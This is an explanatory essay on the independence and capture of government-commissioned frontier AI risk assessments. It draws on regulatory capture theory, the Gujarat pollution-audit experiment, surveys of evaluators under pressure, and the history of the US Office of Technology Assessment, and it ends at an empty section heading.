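# Independence and capture when governments commission frontier AI risk assessments

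## What it means for a government to commission a risk assessment

A frontier AI risk assessment is a study of what harm the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day could do, and how likely that harm is. Some assessments are narrow and technical, such as a test of how much one model can help a novice hack a bank or grow a pathogen. Others survey the whole field, like a literature review, and cover effects on jobs, elections or people's control over the models. Governments now order, pay for and publish these studies. Some have set up a standing body to do this, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Others appoint a panel for a single report or hire a contractor.

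Governments commission risk assessments mainly because AI companies hold much of the evidence. The company that trains a model knows what data went into it, what the model could do before safeguards were added, and what went wrong in internal testing. Outsiders can study the product on sale, but they learn much of the rest only if the company tells them. A legislator voting on a safety law therefore hears about the dangers mostly from the firms it would bind and from critics who have seen less than those firms. Few legislators could judge the raw evidence even if they had it. An official assessment can help with both problems, because the assessors see more of the evidence than the public does and explain it to the people who must decide. But they need a government to commission the work and the company to cooperate in giving them access.

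### Six decisions

The commissioner is the government, ministry or parliament that orders an assessment and sets its terms. The assessor is the body or group that carries it out. The terms between them, called the commissioning relationship, depend on six decisions: what question the assessment will answer, who the assessors will be, who pays and how much, what the assessors may examine, who has final say over the text, and whether the arrangement continues afterwards. The commissioner need not make all six. With frontier AI, the company often decides on access, and an assessor that can examine a model only with the company's consent has a separate problem, called access dependence.

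Suppose a ministry worries that a new model, Heron, could help amateurs break into the control systems of waterworks, and it commissions a report. Heron completes 2 of 100 practice attacks with its safeguards on and 30 with them removed. The correct figure to report is 2 if the ministry asks about the product as sold, and 30 if it asks what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

The other five decisions can also distort the assessment without anyone falsifying a result. Software engineers build the practice targets from current control software because nobody from a waterworks is there to tell them that half the country's plants run on equipment from the 1990s. The budget limits how often the team can try. Suppose Heron pulls off one particular attack once in ten attempts. A team that can afford only one attempt will miss it nine times out of ten. A team that can afford ten has a chance of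 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of seeing it succeed at least once. The company may grant access only to the version with safeguards, in which case nobody obtains the figure of 30. An official deletes the description of the most successful attack from the draft, with good reason, since criminals could copy it, but readers then see only an average. The agreement then lapses, so nobody tests the stronger Heron that the company releases in the spring, and ministers keep quoting last year's report.

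Framing is the choice, made before anyone weighs evidence, of which risks, options and affected people an assessment will consider. It is harder to challenge than a finding, because a reader can dispute a number but may never learn that the assessors left something out, such as older waterworks.

An assessor is independent on a given decision to the extent that nobody with a stake in the findings can use that decision to influence them. The same assessor can have a lot of independence on one decision and very little on another.

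| Decision | Little independence | Much independence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The commissioner fixes it and rules topics out | The assessor can add topics or start its own studies |
| Assessors | A minister or company picks them, or can veto names | A body with no stake picks them on published criteria |
| Money | One interested party pays, year by year | Several funders pay, or one pays a fixed sum for years ahead |
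| Access | The company chooses what to show, and when | The law entitles the assessor to see models and records |
| Text | The commissioner or company can alter or block findings | Both can correct facts and flag secrets; the assessor publishes |
| Continuation | Either can walk away at will | A statute or a long fixed term protects the work |

The nearest published parallel is *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016), a study of European bodies that assess technology for parliaments. It lists nine channels through which outsiders shape such a body: its client, funding, evaluation committee, board, work programme, project staff, project teams, methods of public participation, and the review of drafts. It advises founders to acknowledge this dependence, because the field owes its existence to its clients' support. The study has two gaps when applied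 to frontier AI. It does not include access to the technology among the nine channels, and it charts the influence of parliament, government, science and civil society but not industry, though it acknowledges that industry's influence matters. Access is important because an assessor of an unreleased AI model can't rely on published science as much as an assessor of wind farms can.

### Industry capture, and what resembles it

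An assessor that depends on companies may end up working for them, a concern scholars have long studied in regulators. The classic statement is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his cases was the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to lorries, and the limits tended to be stricter where rail hauls were short and the railways had most to lose. The idea of regulatory capture has been associated with Stigler ever since, although his article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

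Stigler was willing to infer the purpose of a rule from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy. Almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners is bound to find some. An industry may gain through coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it ought to do three things:

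- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since as it aged it would come round to the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways did capture the commission.

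They concede that their standard will miss some real cases, and accept this because they think false alarms are currently the more common error. The weak point of the scheme is the public interest. Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. An assessor's founding mandate could be used in the same way. Industry capture would then mean that the assessor has come to serve the industry it examines instead of the public named in its mandate.

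A mildly captured assessor may still tell the public more than it would otherwise have known. This would resemble what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which the public still gains something from the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or a wholly new system. Capture could also push an assessment toward either alarm or reassurance. The industries Stigler described wanted rules that kept rivals out, while the capture that has caused most concern in recent decades weakens rules and their enforcement. A large AI company could profit from a report that plays down the dangers, or from an alarming one that leads to costly tests small competitors cannot afford.

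Some forms of influence fit the strict definition badly. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) describes officials who absorb an industry's outlook without any bribe or promise of a job. They trust people they see as their own kind, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. In 2010, when a team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large American financial institution, an executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the existing bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak also cites laboratory studies in which people favour fellow members of randomly assigned groups and offer more money to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. The participants were students and strangers playing for small sums, and Kwak admits that in most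 real cases nobody could prove that such influence decided the outcome. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if firms deliberately set out to spread their outlook and the public lost by it. Still, such influence is easy to imagine in a field as small as frontier AI, where an assessor's staff may have trained alongside the researchers whose models they test.

Capture can also happen through information. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models fields where the firm holds most of the knowledge about what a policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. An AI assessor without independent access is in a close to identical position. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" for nearly the reverse problem, in which companies and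 others send an agency more material than it can sift. An AI company could create either problem for an assessor, by withholding the test logs or by sending all of them just before the deadline.

In politicisation, unlike capture, the commissioner skews the assessment to serve its own political aims. A minister seeking AI investment might remove a chapter on job losses, and AI companies might welcome the cut without having asked for it. A rule against company funding would not prevent this.

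Sometimes an assessor sides with the industry because the industry is right, but this can be hard to tell from the outside. Kwak gives the example of a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on a credit card. While the case was under way, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put them beyond the reach of Californian law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The rule looks like a favour to the banks, but the regulator may simply have read the statute that way, and one can argue in good faith that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper. In an AI assessment, honest agreement would be easier to recognise if assessors with no ties to the company reached the same result, or if the assessor had published findings that the company disliked.

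### Whether anyone believes it

Independence concerns who controls an assessment. Credibility concerns whether the intended readers, including the commissioner's opponents, believe the findings. A body can have either without the other. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) points out that most readers cannot check the science themselves, so they judge it by who took part, how the work was done and whose name is on the cover.

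Cash and colleagues separate credibility from two other qualities, salience and legitimacy. Salience means that the information is relevant to a choice decision-makers face and arrives in time. Legitimacy means that people regard the process as fair and think it took their concerns into account. Each audience judges all three for itself, so a report can have them for a ministry and lack them for a trade union. An assessment that seriously lacks any one of them can fail. The governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from those countries.

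These remedies conflict with one another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders will more readily suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding officials protects the scientists' credibility, but the scientists may then spend two years on something nobody needs. Wider participation makes a process fairer, but it can shift the subject away from the decision at hand or make the science look like a negotiation. In an AI assessment, the companies are the most difficult participants to include, because their engineers know the models best but their presence gives critics a reason to disbelieve the result.

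The order of work can ease the conflict. Cash and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of climate change first had regional groups help set the agenda and only later gave the analysis to a narrower group of experts. They studied water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so applying their research to AI companies is an extrapolation, though the conflicts they describe do not seem limited to those fields.

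### Assessment for parliaments

Legislatures faced a version of this problem decades before frontier AI. In the early 1980s, after debates on nuclear, space and cable programmes, the French parliament concluded that it could not assess the government's decisions on science and technology and set up its own body, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* compiled by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions, and it is called parliamentary when done for a legislature. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, was the first such body and the model for many others.

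*Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* (Hennen and Nierling, 2015) describes three usual forms of parliamentary technology assessment. In the first, a committee of members of parliament leads the work, as in Finland, where parliament established the Committee for the Future in 1993. In the second, parliament has its own office, whose staff carry out studies at its request, as Sweden's evaluation and research unit does for parliamentary committees. In the third, an institute outside parliament does the work, with parliament as its main client.

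Outside institutes vary considerably in who makes which decisions. In Norway, according to EPTA in 2017, the government funded the Board of Technology and appointed its 15 members, but the national research council supervised it to keep some distance between the funder and the work. The Dutch minister appointed the board of the Rathenau Instituut from names its sitting members proposed. Some bodies combine the forms. *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe* records that Catalonia's advisory board had nine members of parliament and nine representatives of scientific institutions, who chose the topics together. TAB, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, coordinated that survey in about 2012. Each institution wrote its own chapter, so the survey is a better guide to formal rules than to how much freedom the staff had in practice.

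Parliament is a difficult client under any of these arrangements because its parties want different things. An assessor that favours none of them protects its reputation for fairness. But Hennen and Nierling warn that it also risks a low public profile and may find few defenders when a new majority looks for institutions to close.

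## Does the paying client change the findings?

The best measurements of how a paying client affects an assessment come from outside AI. One is a field experiment on pollution auditors in India whose clients were the polluters. Another is a survey of British academics whose client was the government, which is closer to the position of an AI panel that a ministry appoints.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

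In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in this study hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator. The court included some safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

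Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The old arrangement continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, chosen at random, four things changed:

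- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

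Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. For particulates in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% that they placed between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring.

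Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not hired it. So the improvement did not come from better firms taking the new work.

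The plants under the new arrangement then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

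The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or had the electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, compared with fewer than 10% when it was below one and a half times the limit.

### Which change made the difference

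The experiment can't show that auditors shade their reports for whoever pays them, because every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test the changes one at a time, and their effects probably depend on one another. If the pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and taken money from the plant as well. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old fee, they wouldn't have had enough money to do the measurements.

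There are two non-experimental clues about the effects of individual parts of the new arrangement. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when accuracy pay began. But all the auditors in the new arrangement became eligible for it at once, so some other change at that time could be responsible. The second clue is that auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old arrangement became more accurate at such plants, even though the plant was still paying them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking can help even when the client still pays the auditor.

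Gujarat didn't keep the central pool. Its revised scheme of 2015 assigns auditors at random, sets their fee in advance and rechecks their work, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now assigns the auditors and industry pays the fixed fee. So the polluter pays again, but can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. India's national audit rules of 2025 leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

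A client can also skew the evidence without anyone falsifying results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric drug trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial. In an example from ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Differences in how the trials were run explained little of the sponsorship effect. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, explained more, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help. If the same happens in AI, a company could pay for sound tests and publish only the results it likes.

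### Academics under contract to British departments

A government that commissions research may want good news about its own policies. For *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014) asked academics how often British departments had pressed them for it. The group were staff and students on an undergraduate course at the London School of Economics. They collected 215 reports of government-commissioned research published since 2005, on subjects such as handyman services for elderly people and fraud by benefit claimants. They wrote to the reports' academic authors and to other academics whose university web pages mentioned such work. Of 357 people, 204 (57%) replied anonymously.

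Departments seemed to have the most influence at the start, when the research questions were chosen. In 45% of cases the department arrived with a clear idea of the exact questions, in 27% it left them to the researchers, and in 26% the two sides worked them out together. Among researchers who set their own questions, 23% said their report supported the policy, compared with 50% where the department set the questions and 57% where the two sides set them jointly. One respondent described having to run an experiment without a realistic control group. Another said officials replaced the whole sample of case studies with one that gave more weight to people sympathetic to the policy.

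This is the survey's strongest result, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But departments did not decide at random how much freedom to give researchers. A department might write a restrictive brief for a scheme it already has good reason to believe in, and leave researchers free to study a visibly struggling one as they see fit. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences between the policies.

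Pressure was less common during the research. Only 17% of researchers thought they had too much contact with officials, and they were no more likely than the others to write a supportive report.

About half the respondents (52%) said the department had asked for at least one substantial change to the draft, meaning one that affected the interpretation or weight of a finding. One complained of "huge pressure to spin findings to fit their agenda". Another had added an analysis against their own judgement because an official thought it would make the programme look good. When it didn't, the department's team emailed and telephoned four or five times a day to have it removed, and it was eventually cut from the executive summary.

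Of the 89 researchers who described their response to such requests, 20% made the changes, 74% compromised and 5% changed nothing. The requests were not associated with more favourable reports. Only 15% of those who gave in completely wrote a supportive report, though that group had just 13 people. The LSE group takes this as a sign that researchers gave way on wording but not on substance, as several respondents said they had.

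Departments might also request changes mostly to critical drafts. The comparison sorts final reports only by whether they are supportive, so a damning draft that became a mildly critical report would look like successful resistance. Telling the two apart would require comparing the drafts with the published versions.

Self-reports have other limits. The LSE group acknowledges that academics have a reason to remember standing up to clients, because their reputations rest partly on doing so. Academics also can't see an official's motives, and a request that felt political may have corrected a mistake. A researcher who guesses what the client wants and supplies it unasked has no pressure to report. No commercial consultants answered the group's early approaches, so the evidence leaves out people who may need the next contract more than a professor does.

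Many departments also had research managers who stood between the academics and the policy teams, and some of them defended the research against their own colleagues. The LSE group expects that pressure would be far stronger without these managers.

### Surveys in other countries

Professional evaluators, who judge how well programmes work, report similar pressure. In *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association. About 42% had felt pressure from an important stakeholder to misrepresent findings, and they judged that misrepresentation had followed in 16% of episodes. That 16% is not directly comparable with the 20% of British academics who made every change, because some of those academics may have thought the changes harmless. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that about half of evaluators in Switzerland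 had experienced pressure, most commonly from the people who had hired them. Pleger, Sager and colleagues compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland in *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017), and found that the commissioner was the main source of influence in all four.

*Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2023) put the question to American clients instead. About a quarter of respondents had asked at least once for a more positive presentation of the results, and 30% had asked for parts to be left out. None recalled an evaluator accusing them of applying pressure. The researchers emailed more than 55,000 addresses and ended up with 62 usable cases, so these figures are little better than anecdotes. They still allow a rough comparison of what clients and evaluators remember happening after a client asked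 for changes.

| Who answered | Answers | Changes made | Compromise | No changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British academics, about their latest report (LSE GV314 Group and Page) | 89 | 20% | 74% | 5% |
| American clients, about evaluators generally (Schmidli and colleagues) | 30 | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| Swiss clients, about evaluators generally (Schmidli and colleagues) | 32 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

Academics claim far fewer refusals than clients remember, whereas they would probably claim more if they were exaggerating their resistance. This is mildly reassuring about the British survey, although the countries and questions differ, and clients have their own reasons for saying that their evaluators resisted.

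### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant when an AI company hires its own outside tester. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) both object to letting AI companies choose their auditors, and the experiment supports changing that as part of a package of reforms. But parts of the package would be hard to copy. A back-check on an AI model needs a second team with the same access as the first. The Gujarat auditors also measured known pollutants against legal limits, so a cluster of readings just under the limit looked suspicious. An assessor judging whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a hacker has much more room to be generous, and nobody could detect that generosity from a graph. A company is also unlikely to respond to an honest report as the dirtiest plants did unless a bad result has consequences for it.

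The British survey is a better guide to assessments that governments pay for. It suggests checking what the government asked the assessors to study before checking whether it had paragraphs deleted from their report. For instance, a ministry that asked only about the Heron model as sold would get its reassuring figure without changing the draft.

Neither study tests what happens when an assessor depends on a company for access. In Gujarat the law required the audits, although roughly 30% of the plants failed to submit one in a given year. The British departments commissioned research into their own policies, so the client was usually the body under examination. Even when a government pays the assessor, an AI company that can refuse access after a harsh report has some of the power that a Gujarat plant had over an auditor it could replace. Whether this makes assessors more lenient is a separate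 empirical question. The temptation to be lenient could be stronger than in Gujarat, because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas an auditor there who lost one client could approach hundreds of other plants.

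## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress, which could rarely agree on a policy, whereas the British departments in the LSE group's survey each had policies to defend. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw OTA, which produced about 750 reports and papers between 1974 and 1995 on subjects as different as nuclear waste, wheelchairs and lie detectors. Both parties still thought well of OTA when Congress closed it.

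### Why Congress wanted its own advisers

In the early 1960s the president could call on thousands of government scientists, while members of Congress voted on space and weapons programmes with very little scientific help of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees too often took expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved it.

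The historian Gregory Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces OTA to two separate aims. The first was Emilio Daddario's. A Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, he wanted a body to give early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. Some business leaders suspected regulation in disguise, and opponents spoke of "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee in 1970 that nobody could predict such effects, and that Congress would do better to make polluters pay. The second aim was to get advice from outside the executive branch. It had support in both parties, and Daddario relied on this argument more as the criticism grew. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

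Suspicion of the president also shaped OTA's board. Under the original bill, the board would have had four members of Congress, four public members appointed by the president, the heads of two congressional agencies and OTA's own director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven votes to Congress's four. The House accepted his amendment to give every seat to members of Congress. After negotiations with the Senate, the board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with OTA's director as a non-voting member. The change kept the president's appointees off the board, but it also removed the seats planned for the public. Outside experts instead got an advisory council, which reviewed OTA's work only when the board asked.

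### How the office worked

President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, describes the act's terms, which left Congress in charge of most of the six decisions.

| Decision | Who made it at OTA |
|---|---|
| Question | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board, could start a study |
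| Assessors | The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner; the director hired the staff |
| Money | Congress voted a budget each year |
| Access | Executive agencies had to supply information on request; the board could issue subpoenas |
| Text | The staff wrote the reports; the director and then the board approved their release |
| Continuation | Congress could end the work by voting no money |

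In practice the staff had more say over the question than this suggests. They proposed topics to committee offices, which then "requested" the studies, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Board meetings averaged less than an hour and usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, because aides had already settled any disagreements.

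A full assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000. A small team wrote it with help from contractors. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups, usually met three times to criticise the work, and as many as 100 outsiders might review the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, so a company could object to a finding but couldn't remove it. In 1993, for example, drug company officials sat on the panel for a study of the costs and profits of drug research. The team still included a finding the companies were unlikely to have wanted, that government laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in new drugs.

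OTA had strong legal rights to government information, but companies had no similar duty to help. The board apparently never used its subpoena power, so OTA depended on companies' goodwill. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office by Adam Keiper, quotes a former staff member who remembered European business leaders saying they would not have given anyone else the time of day. The act also barred OTA from running laboratories, so it could review other people's tests but not do its own. The same limit would be a serious handicap for anyone assessing an unreleased AI model.

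OTA's reports set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. This annoyed some readers, including a leading congressman who wanted "clear strategic advice". OTA could still reach firm conclusions about evidence. In 1983 it found no scientific validity in using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of them.

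OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974, its first, to $21.3 million in 1995. In 2019 dollars, the Congressional Research Service puts it at $8.6 million in 1974, $35.1 million at its peak in 1992 and $33.4 million in 1995. Congress also capped the number of employees in most years, at 130 in 1978 and 143 from 1985. Official counts jump to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, possibly because OTA had begun to include contractors.

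### Patronage and its removal

Individual board members used the office for their own purposes even though the two parties had equal numbers on the board. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to help his health subcommittee resolve a conflict between drug manufacturers and government experts. The original plan was to hear the advisory council's views first, but the council was not due to meet for another month, so the board went ahead without it. Harold Brown, the council's chairman, resigned in 1975, which Kunkle attributes to the board's neglect of the council.

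Several board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977 Daddario, OTA's first director, abruptly resigned amid reports that Kennedy wanted the job for one of his aides. A Republican then left the board, complaining that Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. But the episode gave conservatives a reason to distrust OTA, and some still remembered it in 1995.

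The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, took the job only on condition that he could hire and fire staff. By his own account, one senator threatened to halve the budget if he removed the board members' aides, and he answered that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. The aides left, and OTA gained the freedom to choose its own staff, but Congress kept control of its agenda. Peterson's list of priorities, drawn up with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders, included a study of population growth that discussed contraception. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican on the board, objected strongly, and Peterson left in early 1979.

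John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, accepted this arrangement and surveyed committees every year about what they needed. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centrist Brookings Institution, described OTA as "considered highly credible by members of both parties" and credited this reputation to its avoidance of firm stands on policy (quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, 2019).

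### The missile-defence dispute

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, a plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. OTA's managers expected Congress to ask about it. That spring they hired Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy the missiles. Carter had a high security clearance and received a briefing at the Livermore weapons laboratory on its X-ray laser. In November Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, both on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked OTA to publish the results before a hearing in April.

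OTA issued Carter (1984), *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, as a background paper. Its preface explains that such papers support a larger study or explore whether a subject needs one. Background papers went through fewer checks. The board did not have to approve them, and no advisory panel had critiqued this one. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board.

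Board members received the paper on Monday 23 April 1984, and Pressler released it the next day. Carter thought such a defence was so unlikely to work as advertised that neither the public nor the government should count on it. Gibbons read long passages from the paper aloud at the hearing on Wednesday. Many people took the paper for OTA's official verdict because OTA's name was on the cover. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, recommended it as a report by the office.

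On 4 June the deputy secretary of defence, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Its objections deserved consideration because its staff knew the classified details, but it was also running the programme that Carter had criticised. An AI company that disputes an assessment of its own model similarly has both inside knowledge and a stake in the result.

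Gibbons sent Carter's paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: the Berkeley physicist Charles Townes, the retired air force general Glenn Kent, and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. They praised the paper and told Gibbons by telephone not to withdraw it, and he didn't.

Warner objected that all three were "unsympathetic to strategic defense", though he gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed the programme. His case was stronger for other OTA groups. He counted at least nine public critics of the programme and one clear sympathiser among the 25 participants in a workshop on arms control in space that January. The workshop's chairman had called Reagan's speech irresponsible. Carter was on the advisory panel for OTA's next missile-defence study, where Warner thought opponents outnumbered supporters by about four to one.

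These numbers don't show that Carter was wrong. If most physicists who understood beam weapons doubted them, an evenly split panel would have misrepresented the science. Warner offered no survey of expert opinion that could settle the matter. But Gibbons had a stake in the answer and chose the referees himself. Reviewers picked by the board or by a scientific academy would have been harder to dismiss.

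Warner also accused OTA of publishing secrets. An army official had warned Carter and his OTA manager on 10 April that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and those offices never cleared it. Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. According to Kunkle, the charges did not hold up. OTA and the Pentagon nevertheless began drafting a clearance procedure for future OTA documents that used sensitive Pentagon material. Such a procedure protects secrets, but it also lets the department under study read the text early and gives it grounds to request cuts.

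Some of Warner's other proposals would have given politicians more control. He wanted the board to approve everything OTA published, congressional members to nominate some panellists, and advisory panels to be able to veto all or part of a report they judged biased. These changes would have made it harder to publish hasty papers, but also accurate ones that offended enough members. Printing an agency's comments at the back of the report, which he also proposed, would not have had this drawback, and another congressional agency already did it.

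OTA's full assessment in 1985 was more thorough and balanced than Carter's paper but still offered supporters little hope. In 1988, after almost two more years of work, OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used against a Soviet attack, and that nobody was likely to produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* adds that OTA reported that experts broadly agreed that significant parts of the research were in the national interest.

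That year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA "obsessed" with discrediting the programme. In 2016 Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, answered the charge of bias by saying that OTA had simply found that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". The later studies support Holt to some extent. They were slower and better staffed than Carter's, and in them OTA spoke well of the programme's research, which it would have had little reason to do if it were determined to sink the programme. But all three studies came from OTA, so they are weaker confirmation than a study from elsewhere would have been.

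### Objectivity and hidden judgements

Part of the quarrel was about the purpose of the shield, which was not a question of physics. OTA estimated in 1988 that a defence might stop at best "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. That was a failure for someone who wanted to protect cities, but a strategist who only wanted to make a Soviet attack less certain of success might have thought it worth paying for. An assessor has to choose a standard of success, and that choice is an example of framing.

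Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology policy, made a similar criticism of OTA in general in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The Congressional Research Service quotes his view that OTA sometimes fostered the "misleading impression that public policy analysis can be objective", which hid the value judgements involved in framing and carrying out a study. Offering options only partly addressed this problem, since OTA still decided which options to include. Sclove also thought OTA was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social effects.

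Sclove wanted lay people to take part in assessments, as they did in Denmark. Former OTA staff found it absurd to suggest that OTA had shut the public out. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, wrote in *In Memoriam* (1995), his tribute to OTA in the Congressional Record, that nearly 15,000 people were involved in a study of offshore energy that began in 1975. However, OTA more often consulted organised groups with a stake in the result. Fred Wood, a former staff member, conceded that this took time and could still leave some people out. A panel with a trade union and an oil company on it lets each correct the other's facts, but residents who belong to no group remain unrepresented.

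### Neutrality as a means of survival

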